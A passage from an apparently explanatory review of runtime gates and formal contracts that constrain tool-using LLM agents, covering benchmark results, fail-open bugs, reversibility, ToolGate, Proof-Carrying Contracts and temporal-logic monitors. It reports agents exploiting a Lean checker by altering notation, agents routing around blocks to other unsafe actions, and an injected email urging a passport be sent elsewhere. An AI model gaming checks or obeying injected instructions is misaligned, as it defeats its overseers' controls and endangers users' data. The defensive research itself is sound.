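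Most of the improvement came from the tasks where a gate blocked something. On those 26 tasks, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. The agent also became more consistent, succeeding on all five attempts at 26% of tasks with gates, up from 8% without them.

The gates differed widely in quality. Reddy and colleagues counted a block as correct if the benchmark's reference solution does not include the blocked call. They audited five gates, including one for basic economy fares that they left out of the main experiment. The last column shows how the success rate changed when they removed one gate and kept the other four.

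| Gate | What it blocks | Blocks | Correct blocks | Change if removed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancellations that the rules on fares, timing, insurance and flown segments forbid | 161 | 161 (100%) | −2 |
| Read before write | Changes to a record that the agent hasn't read in this session | 90 | 70 (78%) | +3 |
| Baggage | Mispriced free bags, or removals against policy | 42 | 2 (5%) | +3 |
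| Basic economy | Changes that break a rule on basic economy fares | 18 | 15 (83%) | +6 |
| Passenger count | Any change to the number of passengers | 9 | 9 (100%) | +4 |

The baggage gate was as deterministic as the others, but 40 of its 42 blocks were false. The audit covers only blocked calls, so we don't know how many violations the cancellation gate missed, even though its precision was 100%.

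Reddy and colleagues attribute almost all of the gain to the cancellation gate. Their removal test only weakly supports this, because removing that gate lowered success by just 2 points. Removing the passenger gate raised success by 4 points, although that gate had never wrongly blocked a call. Differences this small may be noise, or an agent may make a different mistake after a gate stops it.

The cancellation gate worked best on a task in which the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. The gated agent handled this correctly in all 16 attempts across several settings, while agents without the gate did so at most once in 16. The gate read the booking from the database, so the customer's false information did not affect its decision. But blocking a wrong call does not ensure that the agent finds the right one. In another task, the gate repeatedly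 blocked the agent, which failed all five attempts.

The researchers also tested gpt-5.2, a far stronger model that newer ones have since overtaken. Its success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6% with the gates. This result is less certain because they didn't repeat the experiment, and the confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. The gates blocked at least one call in 43 of 250 attempts, so the stronger model still attempted calls that broke the policy. On three tasks where gates blocked calls, it did worse than it had without them.

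Gates made little difference where the tools already enforced their own rules. In τ²-bench's retail tasks, a forbidden cancellation returns an error and changes nothing. With gates, success fell from 40 of 64 attempts to 37, largely because a bug in the gates blocked corrected calls that the tools would have accepted. On BFCL, a function-calling benchmark where most bad calls also return errors, the gate checked whether the requested function existed and blocked nothing in 200 cases.

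These controls suggest that a simple precondition is often best placed in the tool itself. They also limit how far the airline result generalizes, as do some features of the experiment. Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates from the policy and tested them on the same 50 tasks. They didn't try stating the four rules more forcefully in the prompt. Each block came with an explanation, which may account for some of the improvement.

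Results from other experiments differ on how well agents recover from a refused call. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) tested a gate that refused every change before a successful verification. None of the agent's 467 changes came before verification, compared with 4.3% without the gate, and task success was about the same (49.0% against 46.2%). But in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) cite one where blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings. The agents in that study kept finding other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues caution that this evidence comes from a single study.

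A gate cannot catch every violation by looking only at the current state. *LEANGUARD* replayed τ²-bench conversations from an unguarded agent and found 33 data-changing calls that its rules would have denied. Of these, 14 broke a rule about the state at that moment, 17 broke a rule about what had to happen earlier, and three broke an outright prohibition (one call broke two kinds of rule). For this reason, LedgerAgent, another gate for the same benchmark, records what the agent has observed. Its 2026 description lists 28 handwritten conditions, including one that a flight must have appeared in an earlier search before the agent can book it.

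### When the gate itself fails

A gate is a program and can crash. When one did, Reddy and colleagues let the call through, or "failed open", so that a bug in the gate wouldn't block a legitimate call. This makes sense in an experiment that measures how many tasks an agent completes, because a false block means a failed task, while letting a bad call through loses no real money.

An attacker can exploit a payment gate that fails open, meaning it allows a call when its check can't finish. If a strange character in the payee's name on an invoice crashes the check, the gate will approve the invoice. A gate that fails closed would block the call, so the same attack would only be a nuisance.

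Failing open can also happen by accident. Weng and colleagues found an example in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. An optional check asks a model whether a tool call complies with a security policy. The surrounding code treats an empty reply, an unreadable reply or a failed request as "allow", and five of its six return paths let the call run. Two later guards would block the call if they received an error, but the code has already turned the error into an ordinary approval.

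The default setting matters because many users never change it. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a commercial policy service whose documentation recommends failing closed wherever rules are enforced. But by default, if the service doesn't answer, the call runs and the software logs an alert.

Whether a missing fact blocks a call can also depend on how the rule is written. In *NOMOS*, a precondition blocks the call if the fact it needs is missing, while a "forbidden" rule lets the call pass. The system that translates written policies into rules therefore uses preconditions in preference to "forbidden" rules for anything that needs confirmation or authorization.

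Failing closed can be dangerous when doing nothing is harmful. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), which concerns robots, warns that halting every action may cause a failure when time is short. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) handles this by approving a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous grip or calling for help. The robot can take only these actions when the gate is down. The accounts assistant needs less, but if its gate fails, it should still be able to tell someone that the bills are waiting.

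### False preconditions in coding agents

Every gate so far depends on a rule that somebody wrote, but some preconditions are implicit in the call itself and don't need a written rule. For example, the command `python reproduce.py` can work only if a file of that name exists in the current folder.

In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) examined 4,398 runs in which a coding agent tried to fix a software problem. Of the 120,801 tool calls, 9,595 relied on a false assumption, such as that a file existed or that a library contained a certain function. At least one such call occurred in 46.6% of the failed runs and 32.3% of the successful ones. Where the researchers could trace a recovery, the agent typically needed three more steps and 22,400 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) before it issued a corrected call.

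Their tool, StateMirror, extracts these hidden preconditions and checks them before the call runs. If a script contains the line `from dvc import DVC`, StateMirror derives two conditions: that a package called `dvc` exists and that it defines the name `DVC`. It then inspects the files without running them. In one case, the package existed but didn't define the name, so the script would have crashed.

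Experts labelled 2,508 calls, of which 1,401 were faulty. StateMirror found 1,011 of the faulty calls and raised 64 false alarms, so its precision was 94.0% and its recall, or share of faults found, was 72.2%. The best of three language models that judged the same calls reached 69.4% precision and 53.5% recall. A typical check took StateMirror 1.5 milliseconds and each of the models more than 14 seconds.

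Many of the 390 misses came from conditions that StateMirror failed to extract, such as requirements hidden in a command's options. StateMirror also lets a call pass when it can't tell whether a condition holds. For instance, a file may not exist yet because the command itself will create it, and blocking such commands would often be wrong.

In live runs, the agent's first replacement after a warning worked in 45 of 46 cases. Shan and colleagues also compared blocking the call with only logging it, on 79 tasks where StateMirror had found a fault. Blocking reduced the agent's working time by 15.8% and its tokens by 11.8%, but the agent solved 48 of the 79 tasks either way.

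That fits the retail result, since a missing file normally produces an error by itself, and checking first saves the agent some steps. Because a fault that StateMirror misses usually leads only to an error message and a few more steps, passing uncertain calls is reasonable here, though it would be reckless for `transfer`.

### The gap between check and use

A precondition can be true when the gate checks it and false when the operation runs. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Agents are particularly prone to it, because they often read something, think for a while and then act on what they read.

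Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 AgentDojo tasks that take at least two tool calls and found this pattern in 56, where a later call relied on something that could have changed since an earlier one. They then combined pairs of calls into single tools, so that the model no longer ran between the two. In a test with a messaging service, this shortened the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. Web pages pose the same risk because a page can change between the agent's plan and its click. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that researchers found this problem in ten open-source browser agents.

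A gate already removes most of this delay because it rereads the balance just before the payment. Some time still passes between that reading and the effect, and even a short interval can matter. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tested a workflow in which someone could withdraw an approval after the agent had requested a change. Without protection, all 14 changes went through, eight of them without valid approval. Checks before the tool refused some of these. A further check inside the service that made the change caught an approval withdrawn after the first check.

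The gap can also occur within a single message, because models can issue several calls at once. LedgerAgent's gate checks each call independently. If a gate of this kind checked two transfers before running either, both could pass and together exceed the daily limit, just as they could with two copies of the assistant. Running each call before checking the next solves this for one assistant, but not for two working at once.

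The sturdier remedy is to make the check and the effect a single operation. If the company's ledger is a database, the payment service can put the preconditions inside the command that changes it:

```
UPDATE account
SET    balance    = balance - 200,
       paid_today = paid_today + 200
WHERE  id = 'company'
  AND  balance >= 200
  AND  paid_today + 200 <= 1000
```

If the company has already paid out 700 and two such commands arrive together, the database makes one wait. The first raises the day's total to 900. The database then rechecks the conditions for the second, which would raise the total to 1,100, and changes nothing. The service reports that no row changed, and the gate tells the agent that the call was blocked. This arrangement let no unsafe write through in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues.

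When the preconditions involve several records, the service can use a lock, which lets only one program at a time work on whatever it protects:

1. The service locks the payee's record and the company's account.
2. It reads both and evaluates the preconditions.
3. If they are true, it records the payment. Otherwise it records nothing.
4. It releases the locks.

If a manager tries to remove Hale Plumbing from the approved list during these steps, the removal waits until the payment has finished. This works only if the program that removes payees takes the same lock. Zheng and colleagues describe MasuGate, which uses such locks for shared budgets. A single program that spends from the budget without taking the lock would undo that protection. Complete mediation therefore applies to everything that changes the facts in a precondition, including software unrelated to the agent.

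The lock should cover the check and the effect but not the agent's thinking. Lyu and Zhang (2026), in *CoAgent*, note that a single piece of agent work can involve minutes of computation by the model. If the assistant locked the account from opening an invoice until paying it, every other payment would have to wait. Instead of using such locks, Lyu and Zhang's system tells an agent when another agent's change may affect its plan and leaves the agent to repair its work. On ten tasks with competing agents, the system came within 5% of the correctness of running them one after another and was 1.4 times as fast. That may suit agents that edit the same documents, but it relies on the model's judgment, and a payment limit is supposed to work without that.

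A database lock also doesn't cover another company's systems. If an outside bank makes the payment, the service can first reserve the 200 by adding it to `paid_today`, then send the payment request, and cancel the reservation only if the bank confirms that it didn't pay. If the connection fails before the bank confirms, the 200 stays reserved. The assistant may then be unable to pay a legitimate bill later that day, but it can't exceed the daily limit.

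## Postconditions and invariants: checking effects afterwards or proving them beforehand

Suppose the company gives `send_email` a postcondition that the newest message in the sent folder must have the recipient and text from the call, with no attachment. The gate allows a call, but a bug in the mail service attaches a bank statement to the email. The gate detects the attachment when it checks the folder afterwards, but the statement is already in the recipient's inbox.

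A postcondition can prevent harm only if the gate evaluates it before the effect becomes final. *Cordon* (2026), which describes transactions for agents' tool calls, uses "commit" for the moment when an effect becomes durable or visible outside the system. A database can make a change provisionally, wait while the gate checks the result, and then commit or discard the change. A mail service could likewise hold each message in an outbox while the gate looks for attachments. If the gate checks only after the commit, the value of detecting a failed postcondition depends on what someone can still do about the effect.

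### Undo, compensation and neither

Programmers have long classified operations by how reversible they are. *Revisable by Design* (2026) traces its own classification to the saga pattern, a 1987 method for long database transactions in which later actions compensate for earlier ones.

| Effect | Example | What a failed postcondition is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | The assistant renames an attachment | The gate can restore the old name |
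| Compensable | The assistant books a room that it can cancel for a fee of 20 | The gate can cancel the room and accept the loss of 20 |
| Irreversible | The assistant emails bank details to a stranger | The gate can stop the run, warn the staff and block the tool until someone repairs it |

A payment to the wrong supplier doesn't fit this table well, because the company gets its money back only if the supplier cooperates. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, have a separate class, "hard to recover", for effects whose reversal takes another person, an outside process or unlimited effort. *Task-State Governance* (2026) counts a completed financial settlement as irreversible, but a mistaken notification as compensable, since the agent can send a cancellation. Whether a follow-up email can compensate for a mistaken one depends on the content, since a second message can correct the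 time of an appointment but can't retrieve bank details sent to a stranger.

According to Waghmare and Sufi, exact restoration requires that someone has recorded the old state in full, that the agent already has the authority to write it back, and that nobody outside has seen or acted on the changed state. A backup of the customer list therefore doesn't help once the assistant has published the list.

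Researchers sorted 536 tools from 20 Model Context Protocol servers. Of the 203 tools that change anything, they labelled 115 (57%) irreversible. These labels are drafts made with AI assistance. When one of the researchers reviewed a sample of 148 labels, again with AI assistance, 75 stayed the same and 67 moved to a class that is harder to undo. Few agent systems can undo much. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes rollback as their rarest capability, and reversing outside effects such as payments as rarer still.

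Restoring a file exactly can still destroy someone else's work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and a second writer then edited another paragraph. In all four variants of the file, restoring the saved copy recovered the original exactly but erased the second writer's edit. A procedure that removed only the agent's edit kept the later work. When both edits had changed the same line, this procedure left the file unchanged.

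A gate can also check before a call whether it can be undone. In *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a person records for each tool which other tool reverses or compensates for it, with a score between 0 and 1. POLAR searches for a sequence of calls that would reverse the proposed call, and blocks that call if the lowest score in the sequence is below 0.80. On τ²-bench, POLAR raised the average task reward in 8 of 18 combinations of model and task domain. On the airline tasks, the four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18, but the two strongest scored lower. On the retail tasks, five of the six models scored lower.

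Kang and colleagues note that reward doesn't measure how much harm a gate prevents. POLAR's rule would also block every email from the accounts assistant, including the ones the company wants to send, because it gives a tool with external side effects a score of zero.

### When the gate can't tell what happened

Sometimes the gate can't evaluate a postcondition, or evaluates it too early. Suppose the connection drops just after the assistant has requested a transfer of 450. No reply arrives, but Hale Plumbing may already have the money. If the assistant treats the missing reply as a failure and tries again, it may pay twice.

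In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) let a postcondition check return true, false or unknown. After an ambiguous reply, their software waits and then reads the state. It reports success if the postcondition is true, keeps waiting if the result is unknown, and repeats the call only if the postcondition is false. The repeated call uses the same idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request and ignore it.

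In 300 simulated runs with one small model, duplicate actions fell and task success stayed about the same. But the prompt for the comparison agents told them to retry without checking, so the experiment doesn't show how often agents would do this unprompted.

The key combines the agent, the action, its arguments and a time slot. It can stop a retry from paying Hale twice today, but it won't stop the assistant from paying the same invoice again next week, because the time slot will have changed. It could also block a legitimate second payment of the same amount within one slot.

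### Frame conditions

An ordinary call, like the undo that erased someone's paragraph, can do what it was supposed to do and also damage something else. Suppose a faulty payment service pays Hale 450, updates the balance and the day's total correctly, and also adds a company called Quill Trading to the approved payees. Both postconditions of `transfer` and the invariant hold, but the assistant can now pay Quill Trading because the precondition checks the altered list.

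A frame condition states what an operation must leave unchanged. For the payee list, it is one more postcondition:

`res_body(GET /payees) = prev(res_body(GET /payees))`

The gate already reads the payees before the call, so it needs only one extra read afterwards. But the company would have to write a similar line for its contact list, its payment limits and everything else a transfer shouldn't touch. A shorter way is to declare the tool's footprint, meaning the parts of the state it may change, and require the rest to stay the same. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) proposes such a declaration for every tool, along with a label for the kind of effect.

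Developers can find a footprint by experiment. *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for function calling, compares snapshots of a simulator's state before and after thousands of calls and records which parts each function changed. This method shows what a tool does, which may differ from what it should do. If the payment service added a payee on every transfer, the payee list would be part of its footprint. *StateForge* (2026), which builds simulated environments for training agents, instead declares the permitted effects first, then checks that reads change nothing and that writes stay within their declared scope.

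Frame conditions protect only the state that a gate can read. If the faulty service emailed the payee list to a stranger, the list would be unchanged and the check would pass. Like other postconditions, frame conditions can also fail after a correct call, for example if a manager approves a new supplier during a transfer.

### ToolGate and the record of trusted facts

A failed postcondition can also keep a bad result out of the agent's later decisions. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, describe a system that keeps a typed record of trusted facts alongside the conversation. Each entry has a name, a value and a type, such as `location`, "New York" and text. A tool's precondition refers to this record, and its postcondition refers to the record and the tool's result. If the record is S before the call and the result is r, the record afterwards is:

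- Update(S, r), if r is well-formed and satisfies the postcondition
- S, unchanged, otherwise

In one ToolGate example, a user asks about the weather in New York. The weather tool's precondition requires the record to contain a location, which it does. The tool returns a temperature and the word "sunny", but the postcondition also requires the humidity. ToolGate discards the whole result, marks the tool as failed and calls a second weather tool, which returns all three.

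Liu and colleagues tested ToolGate on ToolBench, which covers more than 16,000 web APIs, and on three kinds of task from MCP-Universe, where agents use live servers. With GPT-5.2, ToolGate passed 85.5%, 93.0% and 91.8% of the tasks in ToolBench's three groups. ToolChain*, the strongest planning method in the comparison, passed 82.8%, 90.5% and 88.5%. On MCP-Universe, ToolGate led by five or six percentage points, but the task sets are small. It passed 15 of 33 repository tasks against 13, and 36 of 40 financial tasks against 34.

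A test that removed parts of the system gives better evidence about the contracts themselves. The table shows the average success rate on the MCP-Universe tasks.

| Version of ToolGate | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 57.0% | 38.0% |
| No precondition check | 52.5% | 34.5% |
| No postcondition check | 46.2% | 30.9% |
| Neither check | 37.6% | 27.2% |

Removing the postcondition check did more damage than removing the precondition check. The postconditions rejected 11.8% of all calls on MCP-Universe, and in more than half of these cases the tool had returned an empty result. A tool can return an empty result with a success code, and an agent that accepts the result may base several further steps on it.

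Discarding a result does not undo the call, however. Trying another tool after a weather request is harmless because the request changes nothing. But suppose `transfer` pays Hale and returns a reply without the required confirmation number. ToolGate would reject the reply and record no payment. The published algorithm has no undo step and moves on to the next suitable tool, which could pay Hale again. The prompt also urges the model to keep trying when a tool fails.

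The paper's safety theorem has the same limit, because it concerns only the record. If the record starts out consistent and the contracts are sound, every accepted result keeps it consistent, whatever the rejected calls did in the world. The benchmarks measure whether agents complete tasks, so the results show that contracts help agents do this, but not how much harm the contracts prevent.

### Turning a later requirement into an earlier check

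If a tool call has an irreversible effect, the company would like to know before the call whether its requirements will still be true afterwards. The weakest precondition, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra introduced in 1975, turns a requirement on the state after the call into a condition on the state before it.

Suppose the account has run down to 900, and the company replaces its invariant with a stricter one: the balance must stay at 500 or more. The bank now charges a fee for each transfer. Nobody knows the exact fee in advance, but the bank has promised that it will be at most 10. After a transfer, the balance will be:

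900 − amount − fee, with 0 ≤ fee ≤ 10

The invariant must be true for every possible fee, so the gate has to assume the worst one. It can allow the transfer only if 900 − amount − 10 ≥ 500, which means an amount of at most 390. For any starting balance, the weakest precondition is:

balance − amount ≥ 510

A transfer of 390 passes because it leaves between 500 and 510. A transfer of 395 fails because it could leave 495. A fee of 5 or less would make it safe, but the fee isn't known beforehand. The condition is the "weakest" because it blocks only the transfers that could break the invariant. A limit of 300 would also protect the balance, but would needlessly block the transfer of 390.

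The weakest precondition must require that every possible result of a call lead to the desired state. Liu and colleagues instead define it with "there exists", so a call qualifies if some result leads to that state. The two definitions agree under their assumption that a tool gives only one result in any given state, but they differ when a fee is unknown. Under "there exists", even a transfer of 400 would pass, because the fee might be zero.

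The calculation relies on the bank's promised limit on fees. If the bank really charges 15, the approved transfer of 390 leaves 495 and breaks the invariant. The gate's logic is valid, but its model of the tool is wrong. A check after the call can't recover the 15, but it shows that the limit on fees is false, so the company can correct the formula before the next payment.

### Proof-Carrying Contracts

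A gate can check the fee example with simple arithmetic. For more complicated requirements, there may be no program that can decide every case. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) leaves the harder work to the agent, which must supply a mathematical proof with each tool call that the call will respect the contract. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a small program can check every step. The gate, called the Airlock, runs the call only if the proof is correct, and otherwise sends back the reason it was rejected. The idea comes from proof-carrying code, a 1997 method in which the supplier of a program also supplies a proof that it is safe to run.

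Finding a proof may take a long search, but checking one is usually quick. The agent can use any model or proof-search program to find the proof, and the Airlock doesn't need to trust any of them.

The running example is a contract between a family and a travel agency. The agency's agent is to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. Three constraints apply at every instant:

- The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees.
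- The passport may go only to the designated consulate.
- Every hotel that the agent books must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, from a model that both sides chose in advance.

In symbols, with *spent*, *disclosed* and *booked* standing for the records of the task:

spent ≤ 2000 and disclosed ⊆ {consulate} and, for every hotel h in booked, rating(h) ≥ 7

Before the work begins, the Airlock receives the passport and the agency's fee of 300 euros. It releases the fee when the agent proves that it has confirmed bookings for all three nights and a granted visa. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets its 300 euros back.

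Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate this with an invented session. The agent tries to book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission, but no correct proof exists because the hotel has no rating yet. The agent requests a rating and receives a 5, and a second request returns the same recorded 5. It then books Hotel Aurora, which is rated 8, for 900 euros. The agent then receives an email with instructions to send the passport to an outside address. It tries to do so, but the Airlock rejects the call because the address isn't the consulate's. The agent also tries to claim its fee too early and fails. The claim succeeds once the bookings are complete and the consulate has granted the visa, and the family can't veto the payment. The Airlock blocks the bad calls without detecting either the commission or the prompt injection.

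### What the agent has to prove

For each tool, the contract includes a model of its effects. This model lists every state that the system may pass through during a call, including errors, delays and changes that other people cause. From the constraints, the model and the information visible to the agent, the Airlock writes the statement that the agent must prove. For every state that fits what the agent can see and satisfies the constraints:

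1. The model allows at least one state during the call.
2. Every state that the model allows during the call satisfies the constraints.

The first condition requires the model to allow at least one state. Otherwise, any claim about "every state" would be trivially true, and the call would pass without any guarantee. The second condition extends the weakest precondition to facts that the agent can't see and to states in the middle of a call.

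The Airlock must write the statement to be proved, because an agent that wrote its own could choose something easier to prove. Ciliberto and colleagues report that agents have already exploited a Lean submission system by changing its notation, so that a valid proof established nothing about the intended statement.

While the agent looks for a proof, the Airlock runs control steps, in which it can wait, correct a problem or end the contract. The agent chooses how many of these steps its proof should allow for, and the proof must cover every state they could lead to. If more steps than that pass, the request expires. Each proof allows only one accepted call.

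A fixed rule can be safe and still block useful calls. A cap of 600 euros a night would keep three nights within the budget, but it would block a first night at 900 followed by two at 500, which total only 1,900. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that their requirement is the most permissive safe one, given the tool models and what the agent can see. For the company's account, an ordinary gate can enforce the exact rule, balance − amount ≥ 510, without requiring proofs. Proofs are useful when nobody can write the exact rule as a quick test.

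### The theorems and their assumptions

The guarantees depend on seven assumptions. None of them requires the agent to be honest or competent.

| Assumption | What it requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | The checker accepts only correct proofs | A bug lets a false proof through |
| Coverage | Each tool model includes every state that a permitted call can reach | The bank charges 15, but the model allows at most 10 |
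| Control | The contract starts in a state that satisfies the constraints, and the Airlock's own steps preserve them | The refund procedure spends more than the budget |
| Execution integrity | The Airlock runs exactly the call whose proof it checked, once and in time | Another program changes the amount after the check |
| Fidelity | The records stay a valid description of the world | A supplier charges for a payment that the records omit |
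| Adequacy | Records that satisfy the constraints imply the protection that the parties specified | The parties want a limit on all spending, but the clause leaves out fees |
| Isolation | The agent can affect the system only through the Airlock | The agent has its own password for the payment service |

The first theorem states that, given sound checking, coverage, control and execution integrity, the constraints hold at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever calls and proofs the agent submits. The argument is by induction on operations. The contract starts in a state that satisfies the constraints, and the Airlock's control steps preserve them by assumption. A tool call runs only with a correct proof that every state in the tool's model satisfies the constraints, and by the coverage assumption, the model includes the real states.

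A second theorem establishes that a contract can end in at most one of three ways. It may never start because the starting conditions aren't met. It may settle, but only from a state where the agent has reached the goal. Or the Airlock may terminate it after finding a reason, such as an approaching deadline.

These two theorems are about records. If fidelity and adequacy also hold, a third theorem extends the guarantee to the world, so the protection the parties specified holds throughout the contract. Isolation makes the result independent of the agent, so the parties can examine the tools once, with no agent present, and the guarantee covers any agent that later uses them. If the contract has a deadline, the Airlock also begins settlement or termination by then.

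Another theorem lets developers reuse their work. If they have established coverage and fidelity separately for a payment tool and a booking tool, both properties also hold for a contract that uses the two together, provided that running one tool causes no effects that the other's model excludes. Ciliberto and colleagues provide machine-checked proofs in Lean, but Lean can't check whether a real bank or hotel behaves as modeled.

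### When compliance means safety

The travel budget shows what it takes to connect records with the world. As with the earlier reservation of 200 for an outside bank, the Airlock reserves the maximum charge in a ledger before it sends a payment instruction. The connection then has three links:

actual charges ≤ limits in the payment instructions ≤ reservations in the ledger ≤ 2,000

The contract enforces the last inequality. The middle one holds if the Airlock keeps every reservation and no other program can issue payments. The first depends on the provider never charging more than the limit in each instruction. If it does, the ledger can show 1,900 when the family has spent 2,100.

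A record that a hotel confirmed a room does not show that the room is still booked. If the hotel confirms at noon and cancels an hour later, the record is still true, and the contract could release the agency's fee because of it, even though the family no longer has a room. If the family wants to pay only for rooms that the hotel is still holding, the contract must include that condition, and the hotel must commit to holding them.

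Isolation amounts to complete mediation, which any gate needs. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest running the agent in a container or small virtual machine with no network connection, except to the model provider if the contract allows it. But the provider receives whatever the agent sends it, even if every tool call carries a correct proof. If this information must stay private, the parties need to run the model on a machine they control or on hardware that protects data during use.

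### The remaining risks

The most basic risk is that the contract omits something its parties care about. A travel contract might require a flight and a hotel without requiring their dates to match. The agent could then prove that every call is acceptable and still produce a useless trip. Ciliberto and colleagues propose that AI systems help draft contracts and look for such cases before anyone signs. One side may also propose clauses that look harmless but favour that side, so the parties need to review the whole agreement.

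The Airlock can also block a safe call because the agent has no proof that it is safe. No general procedure can decide every statement that a contract might generate, and the agent may not find an existing proof before its request expires. The constraints still hold, but the family may have no hotel. Deadlines aside, the theorems don't guarantee that the work gets done. For example, the payment service may fail to complete a payment that the Airlock has approved.

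Someone must also be responsible for the unproved assumptions. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest a list that shows, for each assumption, who is responsible for it, how the parties will reduce the risk, or whether they accept it. A payment provider might promise to refund any charge above the limit. That would compensate the family for an overcharge, but no refund could make up for a passport reaching the wrong person.

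A contract that works perfectly for its parties can still harm others. Two companies could use one to hold each other to a harmful agreement, or one party could use it to make a threat more credible. The Airlock enforces whatever the parties agree to, so its operators may need to refuse some contracts or require outside approval for them.

It is also unclear how well the method works in practice. Ciliberto and colleagues report no trials with real agents, and their theory covers one agent under one contract. They recommend that future tests count completed tasks as well as violations and rejected calls, because an Airlock could prevent every violation by rejecting every call.

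## Contracts that depend on earlier calls

Three transfers of 400 are each within the single-transfer limit of 500, but together they total 1,200, which exceeds the daily limit of 1,000. A formula about one call's arguments can't catch this, but the contract on `transfer` can, because the gate reads a running total from the ledger. Many services keep no such total, though, and a ledger doesn't record whether a manager approved a deletion or where the assistant found an address. To enforce rules that depend on such facts, the gate needs a history, which is a record of earlier calls, results and approvals.

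### A counter in the gate

Suppose the ledger stopped offering `GET /paid_today`. The gate could keep the total itself in a counter, `paid`, which starts each day at 0. Before each transfer it checks that `paid + amount <= 1000`, and if it allows the call, it adds the amount to the counter. On a day with three bills of 400, it makes these decisions:

| Call | `paid` before | Total if allowed | Decision | `paid` after |
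|---|---|---|---|---|
| `transfer("Northgate Paper", 400)` | 0 | 400 | Allow | 400 |
| `transfer("Hale Plumbing", 400)` | 400 | 800 | Allow | 800 |
| `transfer("Ostrom Cleaning", 400)` | 800 | 1,200 | Block | 800 |

The counter must stay at 800 after the blocked call. If the gate added the 400 and did not subtract it, it would also block a later transfer of 200, which the limit permits.

A counter covers only the payments that pass through the gate. If an employee pays a bill through the bank's website, the ledger's total rises but the gate's counter doesn't. The counter also has to track the account across sessions, because a gate that started a new counter for each session would let the assistant pay out 1,000 in every one.

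The contract also has to define "day." If the counter resets at midnight, the assistant can pay 1,000 at 23:50 and another 1,000 at 00:10. A limit on the total paid in any 24-hour period prevents this, but the gate then has to store the time and amount of each recent payment instead of a single number.

### Approval before deletion

For the rule "no deletion of x without an earlier approval of x", the gate must remember which objects someone has approved. Metric first-order temporal logic, which adds operators for time to first-order formulas, can state the rule in one line:

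□ ∀x. (delete(x) → ◆ approve(x))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □ | "Always": what follows is true at every moment of the run |
| ∀x | "For every x": what follows is true whichever object x stands for |
| → | "If ... then": when the left side is true, the right side must be true too |
| ◆ | "Once": what follows is true now or was true at some earlier moment |
| ◆[0, 24] | The same, but only within the last 24 hours |

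Suppose the assistant can delete old invoices, and managers approve deletions on a page the assistant can't use. A manager approves the deletion of invoice 17. The assistant then issues `delete(17)`, and the gate finds the approval and allows the call. When the assistant issues `delete(18)`, the gate blocks it. Without the variable x, the rule would require only that some approval come before any deletion, so the approval for invoice 17 would let the assistant delete every old invoice.

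The "metric" part of the logic is the time limit. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) demonstrated it in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* with a short log they wrote. The rule requires consent within the 24 hours before a data export. Someone consents at hour 0, so an export at hour 12 passes, but one at hour 48 violates the rule. After a new consent at hour 50, an export at hour 60 passes.

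An approval under the "once" operator never expires. This hardly matters for deletions, but the same rule for payments would let the assistant pay an approved invoice any number of times. The logic's "since" operator can prevent this. The rule can require that, just before a payment, nobody has paid the invoice since a manager approved it, so that each payment needs its own approval.

The gate doesn't have to reread the whole history for every call. For the deletion rule, it can store the latest approval time for each object. MonPoly, the existing program that Kekatos and colleagues used to check logs against formulas, processed at least 52,000 events a second and used at most 14 megabytes of memory.

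### Five general rules on recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues then tested whether general rules of this kind could recognise attacks on agents. Each of their five rules requires an earlier approval for one type of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, paying money, sending data out, or changing a device or configuration. They replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo and STAC rather than running agents themselves. STAC is a benchmark of 483 attacks that each combine several harmless-looking calls into a harmful sequence.

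| Recorded runs | Runs that broke a rule |
|---|---|
| STAC attack chains | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo runs without an attack | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |

The results varied widely between AgentDojo's task areas. In banking, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs. In travel, they flagged 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of harmless runs. A gate that interrupted four in five harmless banking tasks would be of little use to the company, and Kekatos and colleagues recommend the general rules only for selecting runs that a person should review.

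The cause is missing information in the logs. None of AgentDojo's 6,899 GPT-4o runs contains an approval, and neither benchmark records when events happened. Without approvals, ◆ approve(x) is always false, so the rule "every payment needs an earlier approval" flags every payment. A list of risky words in tool names would have given the same verdicts. A bug in the monitor is an unlikely explanation, because four monitoring programs, one of them with a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged exactly the same 347 STAC chains.

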